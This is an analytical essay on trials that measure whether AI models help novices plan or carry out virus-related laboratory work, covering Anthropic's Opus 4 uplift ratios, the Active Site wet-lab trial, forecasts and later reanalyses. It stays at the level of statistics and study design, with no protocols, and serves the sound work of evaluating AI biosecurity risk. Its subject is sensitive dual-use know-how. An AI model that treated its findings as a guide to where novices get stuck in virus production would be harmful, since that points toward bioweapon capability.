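If a project has five steps that must all go right, and a person's score is the chance of getting each step right independently of the others, someone who scores 25% succeeds with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Someone who scores 63% succeeds with probability 0.63⁵, or about 10%. A score 2.5 times as high therefore makes success about 100 times as likely. But if nobody can complete one of the five steps, the chance of success is zero in both groups, however well people do on the other four. The critical failures in every plan are consistent with this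 second case, although a determined person might discover and fix a failure that is critical on paper.

A ratio of marks also depends on the rubric's zero point. If every participant in the Opus 4 trial got 10 points for material that anyone could find online, removing those points would change the ratio from 63/25 to 53/15. It would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, past the acceptable level, even though the plans and the 38-point difference between the groups would be unchanged.

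Deloitte updated its rubric between Anthropic's two rounds of trials, which lowered Sonnet 3.7's measured uplift from about 2.1 to 1.53. But the levels of 2.8 and 5 stayed the same. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the ratio would have been about 3.5.

Estimating risk requires knowing how many people or plans reach a fixed standard, which an average score of 63% does not show. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups as a chain of stages, including how many people have the skill, how many would try, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Both of its inputs for the effect of AI depend on such standards. It considers a system that enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps people write attack plans an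 expert panel would rate as satisfactory. In the model, about 11 times as many people could then make a virus, and the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

Counting only plans that meet a strict standard can also leave very few non-zero scores to compare, as happened in a more recent planning trial. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices who planned the reconstruction of a virus, ten using the Beam model and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the comparison between the models rests on the other three people. One non-zero score out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, yet the developers concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift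 over using the internet alone. The low scores suggest that the task was hard for novices even with a model's help.

A partial-credit rubric like Deloitte's lets a small trial detect a difference, but the difference is hard to translate into risk. It would help to report both the average score and the number of plans without a critical failure, which was zero for Opus 4.

### Epoch AI's critique

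Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Many of the tests were public benchmarks on which models had already overtaken experts. Companies described others, including Anthropic's uplift trial, in too little detail for readers to tell what they measured. Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind its figures of 2.8 and 5, so outsiders had to trust its conclusions, even though companies have an incentive to test or report too little.

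Some of this secrecy is reasonable, as Ho and Berg acknowledged, because a rubric for a good weapons plan is partly a guide to writing one. That does not justify leaving out the range of the scale, the exact group sizes or the meaning of the ± figures. Anthropic's record here is better than one would expect from the general argument about incentives, because it published a result that counted against its own product and accepted the disadvantages that followed. Other companies had published less. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear risk levels for any of their individual biological evaluations.

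Their other main objection was that written plans do not test manual laboratory skill, and test access to equipment and materials marginally at most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot with untrained participants, also distinguishes between knowing how to describe a dangerous design and being able to carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has cautioned that extra information may not overcome these practical barriers. It recommends that companies use evidence of uplift mainly to decide whether they need further assessment or safeguards.

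Ho and Berg thought that sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. They reasoned that benchmarks are better at ruling risk out than at showing it, and the same applies to a planning trial. If Opus 4 had not helped people even on paper, it would have been unlikely to help them much in a laboratory. Since it did help on paper, the trial neither ruled the risk out nor proved it. That result supports a precautionary decision under a policy that requires the company to rule the risk out, but it does not support a claim that Opus 4 makes an attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

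Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) makes a similarly limited claim. It calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" that show it is plausible for AI to help a malicious non-expert more than the internet does. It also reports, without giving counts, that people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group, and says this is more relevant to success than the average score.

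Anthropic also disclosed a 2024 laboratory pilot in which some participants had a version of Claude and others had only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but only eight people took part. Even if they were split evenly, a trial that small could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. The procedures were also basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for Claude to help. Anthropic thought the control group's success suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. That evidence is also weak, because the trial was small and the tasks were easy. Anthropic was by then co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

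## The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices do hands-on biology. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and was partly funded by a grant from the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed a sequence of tasks that models the production of a virus. The trial had 153 participants and much stronger safeguards against bias than the earlier trials, but only nine people completed the sequence, so chance still had a large influence on the main result.

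### Participants and tasks

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

The trial had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting), growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and the primary outcome was completing all three.

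Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. These tasks are much closer to real laboratory work than writing a plan is, but the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

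### Keeping the two groups apart

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the control group and 77 to the AI group, with separate randomization for the morning and afternoon sessions. The computer program that made the assignments used random numbers from a public source, and the researchers had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the assignments.

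The control group used laptops and phones supplied by the study. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and had no access to email or messaging. The AI group had the same internet access plus every model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the results mostly concern the older models.

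All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups. In a later survey, four people in the control group admitted using AI during the study, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion. Even if they had received the full benefit of AI, their use would have reduced the measured effect by only about 5%.

Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together. The scientists who assessed the samples, the investigators and the statisticians did not know who had used AI. Most of the success criteria were laboratory measurements, which depend less on a grader's opinion than the grading of a written plan does. The two groups worked in separate spaces, which stopped controls from looking at an AI user's screen, but any advantage of one space over the other would look like an effect of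 AI.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial and its primary outcome before participants started, and a detailed analysis plan while the trial was under way, before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in. The researchers replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. After the trial ended, they also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original amount reliably. Both changes came before unblinding, so the researchers could not have chosen them to favour one group.

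### The planned comparisons

Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core sequence, for a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The table shows this result and the results for the individual tasks.

| Outcome | Control group | AI group | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
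| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The main ratio is sensitive to small changes in the number of successes. One more success in the AI group would have raised it from 0.79 to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18. Neither change would have made the result statistically significant. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, to reach p < 0.05.

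Active Site explained the low completion rate by saying that the chance of finishing the sequence is the product of the chances of finishing each task. This would be right if success on one task were unrelated to success on another. Multiplying the control group's three rates gives 1.2%, or about one person in 76. Five succeeded, because people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others and nobody could start virus production without first keeping cells alive. The primary outcome therefore depended on a few unusually capable people in each group.

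Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 controls. These figures come from the full analysis set, which counts everyone in their assigned group, including people who dropped out. Hong and colleagues also analysed a per-protocol set, which includes only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early. In that set, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5%), and the p-value was 0.025, down from 0.059 in the full set.

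The exclusion removed 13 AI users and 12 controls. Two in each group had succeeded and the other 21 people had failed, so both success rates rose, and the gap between them grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points. The full analysis set is the safer basis for a conclusion, because attendance came after random assignment and might depend on having AI. If a chatbot kept some struggling participants going while similar people in the control group gave up, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The nearly equal numbers excluded are mildly reassuring, and there is some justification for excluding people based on attendance, since a determined attacker would presumably keep turning up.

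The p-values for cell culture are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. They come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require p < 0.0125, which neither analysis meets. OpenAI did correct for multiple comparisons in its earlier GPT-4 study.

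A planned exploratory analysis of speed also favored the AI group. The median time to succeed at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 days without it. Across all participants, counting those who never succeeded up to the end of the study, the AI group was about six days faster on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). This result is not fully independent of the success rates, because a group with more successes will also tend to have a shorter average time. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did improve" cell culture performance, but "probably improved" would fit the evidence better.

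### Pooling the five tasks

After seeing how few people had finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the results of all five tasks together. This was not in their plan. It uses 765 pass-or-fail results, five for each participant, instead of relying on nine completions. In simplified form:

log-odds that person i succeeds at task j = ease of task j + (effect of AI on task j × AI access of person i) + skill of person i

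The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AI access is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others. The skill term accounts for some people being better at every task, so that the model does not treat five results from one person as results from five people.

The model also assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related. It estimates how much the effects vary and moves each task's estimate towards their average, with the largest adjustments for tasks that have little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The method is Bayesian, which means it starts from a rough prior assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. The result is a credible interval, a range that contains the true effect with a stated probability, given the model and the data.

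For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, it estimates 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of a benefit. The confidence interval for the primary outcome has the same upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence, since the two intervals are for different quantities.

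The model's estimate for the core sequence is above 1, even though fewer AI users than controls completed it, because AI users did better on four of the five tasks and the model uses those results as evidence about the sequence too. This is sensible if AI helps with laboratory work in general, but it would be misleading if AI helped with growing cells and gave bad advice about assembling DNA, because the good results on cell growth would hide the problem with DNA assembly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat transcripts, attributed part of the disappointing result to wrong advice on the cloning task.

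The data provide little evidence on whether pooling was justified. Hong and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting, with higher scores being better. The pooled model scored −309.0, only slightly better than the −310.8 for a version that estimated each task's effect separately. Leaving out individual skill made predictions much worse, with scores around −363. The evidence for differences between people is therefore far stronger than the evidence for a shared effect of AI.

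The ratio for a "typical" task is also hard to interpret because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The control group's success rate on micropipetting was 77.6%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if every AI user had succeeded. For cell culture, the limit was 1.81. A ratio of 2.62 is possible only on tasks that most people fail without AI.

### Partial progress

These comparisons count a person who almost finished as a failure, the same as one who never began. To account for this, Hong and colleagues had registered an easier milestone for each task in advance. A larger share of AI users reached it in cell culture (75% against 64%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%), while the rates for virus production were almost equal at 13%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

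The researchers then divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 smaller steps and compared how many people in each group had completed each one. In this exploratory analysis, the AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of cloning.

The 22 steps are not separate trials, so a lead on 21 of them is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 coin flips. Anyone who finishes the fifth step of a task has also finished the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. The same people also did all the tasks, which was the weakness in Gary Marcus's coin-flip argument about GPT-4. Some of the early steps require very little, such as reporting that one has started or requesting materials, even if they are the wrong ones. A chatbot could therefore improve results on these steps by encouraging more people to begin, without making them better at the work.

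Hong and colleagues handled the overlap between steps with an ordinal regression, a model for outcomes that fall in a natural order. For each task, they used the furthest step each person reached to estimate one odds ratio, which describes how much AI raises the odds of getting beyond any given step. The probability that this ratio was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks, which is moderately good evidence that AI helped people get further. This method uses far more of the data than a count of complete successes does.

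The model assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. Cloning fits that assumption poorly, because the AI group led until the final step and then fell behind. The final step matters most for judging danger, since a partly assembled virus does not infect anyone. Partial progress matters to the extent that people with more time would turn it into success. The trial stopped after eight weeks, so it could not test whether they would.

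### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers did calculate in advance how many participants they needed. Their calculation went wrong because of the success rates they put into it. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 53% of controls would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production. For two pass-or-fail outcomes with probabilities p and q and correlation ρ, the chance of succeeding at both is

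pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

Here that gives

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 0.321

Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives the 18.8% success rate that Hong and colleagues assumed for the control group. They assumed 40.4% for the AI group. They wanted 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, for which the z values are 1.282 and 1.645. The sample-size formula then gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596] / 0.216² ≈ 72 per group

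Hong and colleagues reported a requirement of about 75. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

The assumption about cell culture was accurate. In the control group, 55% succeeded, against an expected 53%, although the paper's discussion describes this rate as much higher than anticipated. The other two assumptions were far too high, as only 18% of controls succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Hong and colleagues concluded that the work was considerably harder for novices than their experts and pilot tests had suggested.

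The next table shows how much the required size depends on these assumptions. Every row uses 90% power and a one-sided 5% test.

| Effect to detect | Control rate | AI rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| Forecasters' median expectation | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| A 15-point gain over the observed control rate | 6.6% | 21.6% | 88 |
| A doubling of the observed control rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |

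If the forecasters had been right, the trial would have had about 77% power, or somewhat less with Fisher's test. That is below the target but still respectable. The same approximation gives only about 39% power to detect a doubling of the observed control rate.

Hong and colleagues' calculation after the trial is consistent with this. They found 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12% and 17% in the AI group. Power calculations done after a trial are often criticized because researchers often use the observed effect, which only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the control rate from the data but choosing effect sizes that were of interest.

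A larger trial would have been expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the paper's co-authors, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 350 people per group would cost about $8.7 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because METR says that most of the costs are fixed. By comparison, METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran.

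### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey.

| | Control group | AI group |
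|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small, and none of their tests comparing the groups of forecasters was statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner.

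Much of the virologists' error was in predicting how novices would do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would add 10 points, slightly more than the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' medians. But the implied ratio of performance with AI to performance without it is about 1.3 for the virologists, much lower than the superforecasters' 2.

METR argues that measuring the control group's success rate was valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed so widely about it. Designers of a later trial can now start from a realistic figure. An identical trial would have about 86% power to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a future effect.

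The forecasters changed their views of the danger only a little. Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of them answered a second survey. They estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a major disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected the benefit from AI to grow slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. If the control group's rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per group to detect the difference from 11% with 90% power.

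### The same data as a difference and as a ratio

METR calls the trial very informative, while Hong and colleagues call it underpowered. Both descriptions are reasonable, because how informative the trial is depends on how one expresses the effect.

The risk difference for the core sequence was −1.4 percentage points. Its 95% interval is about −9 to +6 points by the simple formula and −9.9 to +6.9 by the method Hong and colleagues used, which works better with small counts. Both intervals exclude the 15-point gain that forecasters expected and the 21.6-point gain that the researchers planned for.

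The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is consistent with AI doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Because only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, a doubling would add only 6.6 percentage points, which is also just inside the interval for the difference in success rates.

The upper limits of the two intervals are compatible because the control group's true rate is also uncertain. Multiplying the observed control rate of 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points, which the interval for the difference excludes. But with five successes among 76 people, the true control rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If the true ratio is 2.62, the rates that best fit the data are about 3.3% without AI and 8.6% with it, a difference of only about 5 points.

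Hong and colleagues named the difference in success rates as their primary measure in the analysis plan, but in the main text of the paper they report the ratio and give the difference only in a table at the end. They conclude that AI "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The evidence supports this if a substantial increase means more than about seven extra successes per hundred novices, but not if a doubling of the success rate counts as substantial. The researchers did not set a margin in advance that would settle which meaning applies.

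The choice between the ratio and the difference matters even more outside the laboratory, where success without AI is probably much rarer because people also have to obtain equipment and materials. If one novice in a thousand would succeed there unaided, applying the trial's upper limit for the ratio means AI would add at most 1.6 successes per thousand people. Applying the upper limit for the difference raises that maximum to 69. A fixed gain of 69 per thousand seems implausible when other obstacles stop most people, which favours using the ratio. But the trial measured the ratio much less precisely than the difference, and did not test whether the ratio stays the same when the work becomes harder.

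## Why the laboratory trial found so little difference

METR noted that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. The four main explanations are that novices lacked manual skills that a chatbot cannot teach, that the models gave wrong advice, that participants used the models badly, and that the trial was too small or too short to reveal a benefit. More than one can be true. They have different implications for newer models, which could give better advice but could not supply the missing manual skills.

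### Manual skill

Much laboratory know-how is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That comparison may favour YouTube, because AI users could divide their time among models from three companies.

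The results of the individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Cell culture relies heavily on tacit skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the control group managed it without a mentor, and it was the task with the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. AI users did slightly worse than controls on molecular cloning, part of which is a puzzle people can solve on a computer.

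Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol reliably and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

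American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, but most of those graduates had teachers, so the figure is weak evidence of what people can learn alone. The trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. About 80% passed the pipetting test, but only 17% completed cloning and 15% produced the virus. Eight weeks seems to be enough for many people to learn a basic technique, but it may be too short for most to become reliable at longer procedures.

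### Wrong advice

For the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and a suitable method for joining them, before they started the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most seem to have failed during the laboratory work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. They reclassified people by the DNA they used in their last attempt.

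| Outcome of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right components and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Of the people in the trial, 33 used the right components, and 29 of them also used the right method. Of the 65 people who failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. The original coding implied 12 out of 56, or 21%.

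The transcripts suggest that the models were partly responsible for the small difference. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested their first materials sooner than controls but were no more likely to request the right ones.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. But correct advice on cloning alone would probably not have changed the main result in 2025. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so they could produce the virus without completing the cloning task. Fourteen AI users produced the virus, and four completed the core sequence. For the result to be statistically significant, at least 13 of those 14 would have had to succeed at cloning too.

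### Why the 41% is not a causal estimate

Despite random assignment, the 29 people with a workable plan were not comparable to the others, because they had already succeeded at one difficult step. The abilities that helped them choose a workable plan may also have helped them with the laboratory work.

The other 31 people who requested materials would therefore probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time, even with perfect advice. At 41%, they would have added about 13 successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or about 32%. A reasonable range for the AI group's cloning success rate with perfect advice is from 16%, the rate observed, to about 32%. This range ignores chance variation. The 41% comes from only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

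Classifying people by their last attempt may also inflate the figure. Suppose someone chose the right components, made a mistake at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones. The reanalysis would count this person as having chosen wrongly, which removes a bench failure from the calculation.

Comparing the 41% with the same rate in the control group would not solve the problem. Suppose each group has 20 skilled people, who succeed at the bench half the time, and 20 less skilled people, who succeed 10% of the time. Without AI, only the skilled people choose the right components, and 10 of them succeed. With AI, all 40 choose the right components, and 12 succeed. The AI has produced two more successes, but the success rate among people who chose the right components has fallen from 50% to 30%. Someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that AI made people worse at laboratory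 work.

### How participants used the models

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice cannot describe. METR suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, but says more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

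If poor use was the main obstacle, one might expect heavier users to have done better. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Neither measure of use clearly predicted success:

- For tokens per session, the odds ratio was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).
- For images uploaded, it was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

The researchers say this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to better results. The evidence is weak because the intervals are wide and participants chose how much to use the models. A participant whose cells keep dying has more questions to ask, so difficulty can lead to heavier use and hide a real benefit. The analysis also leaves out cloning, where bad advice seems to have mattered most.

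People with more AI experience before the trial did not clearly gain more from access either (p = 0.12). But comparing effects between subgroups takes far more data than measuring one overall effect. If half the participants had been experienced AI users, the trial could have reliably detected a difference in the benefit for cell culture between the two halves only if it was at least about 44 percentage points.

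Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while controls became more confident that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so neither seems to have found the tasks harder than the other did. The AI users may have lost confidence because of wrong answers, poor questions or both.

In practice, the effects of novices' prompting skill and the model's ability are hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle low-quality prompts much better than mid-2025 models did. A vague question that got a novice a misleading answer in 2025 might now get a useful one, even if novices have not become any better at asking. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more than the four hours of training they received. That would show what novices can achieve once they are proficient,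 but it would be less informative about people who use a chatbot without any training.

### The length of the trial

The trial could have missed a real benefit because its sample was small, but that is not evidence that there was one. The trial was also short, which Active Site gives as one likely reason that so few people in either group finished.

Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. The control group progressed more slowly, so its typical member had less than two weeks for virus production, while the typical AI user had about four. The extra time may account for some of the AI group's lead on that task.

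A longer trial could have widened or narrowed the gap. AI users would have had more time to turn partial progress into success, but slower participants in the control group would have had more time to catch up. Participants who had chosen the wrong components would have benefited only if they or the model eventually found the mistake.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift* reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Their task was to insert DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. The task took three days, and each participant had up to two attempts.

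On the first attempt, three AI users and one control completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four AI users and three controls. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein in samples from three AI users and two controls. An expert offered help to participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

With five people per group, only an extreme result can be statistically significant. Suppose four people succeed, all of them AI users. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In five of them all four are AI users, and in another five all four are controls. The two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is therefore

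(5 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.048

The table gives the p-values for this and other results.

| Successes, AI group against control group | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 against 1 (the first attempt) | 0.52 |
| 4 against 3 (after two attempts) | 1.00 |
| 4 against 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 against 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 against 1 | 0.048 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.048 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.008 |

Only the last three results favour AI at the usual 5% significance level. If AI truly raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, as the first attempts might suggest, a trial of this size would reach significance only about 14% of the time. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 20 people per group to detect an effect that large reliably, and somewhat more with Fisher's test.

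The researchers knew that the pilot was too small for a significance test, and they argue that uplift studies should not be built around such tests because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail how people work with AI and where they make mistakes. During preparation, for example, they noticed a problem that a success rate would not have revealed: an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and audio, often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

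The reanalysis of the cloning task supports the case for studying mechanisms, because notebooks and transcripts revealed failures that the original coding had missed. But differences between people are a reason to randomise more of them, not to stop estimating the effect. A developer deciding whether a model provides significant help also needs a rough estimate of how many more people would succeed with it, and knowing why the model helps or misleads people does not provide one.

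The researchers' rule of thumb for sample size is less convincing. They suggest setting the size of the AI group to about the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up on AI after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, which they say would help to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance that an attacker gives up is different from the chance that AI makes someone succeed. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one such success, and one success would not be enough to show that AI had caused it.

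Their proposal to divide the work into segments is more useful. Participants could start each segment even if they had failed the one before. In the cloning task, everyone would receive the right components before the hands-on step, so researchers could compare the full randomised groups instead of only the people who had chosen correctly.

### More recent evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more positive results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also said its internal studies had found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting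 experiments.

These findings are compatible with the 2025 trial. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, not carrying it out. The statement that novices can succeed does not establish how many more succeed because of AI, and some novices in the 2025 trial succeeded without it.

Newer tools may also help with manual skill. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system built by a team from Stanford and Princeton. A camera in the goggles films the wearer's hands, and a display warns them if they reach for the wrong tube. This could help a novice who does not notice a mistake and so would never ask a chatbot about it. The results of a chatbot trial may therefore not apply to people using such a system.

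In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark can show whether models have become better at reading laboratory results but, like other benchmarks, it does not test how well novices would use those models.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

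Some critics argue that the trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial finds uplift among novices, the model may have been helping trained people for a long time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices.

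Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI (p = 0.27). But they had recruited only people with very little laboratory experience, so the trial cannot settle whether more experienced people would gain more.

One reply is that there are far more novices than experts. The expected number of additional successful attacks from a group is

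number of people who would try × increase in each person's chance of success

Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, or 300 people in a population of 300 million. At the 2022 rate, American universities award about 2.6 million biology degrees in 20 years, so only two or three of the 300 would have one. Graduates would account for most of the additional attacks only if AI raised their chance of success by more than 100 times as many percentage points as it raised a novice's. This comparison holds for any rate of attempts, as long as the rate is the same for both groups.

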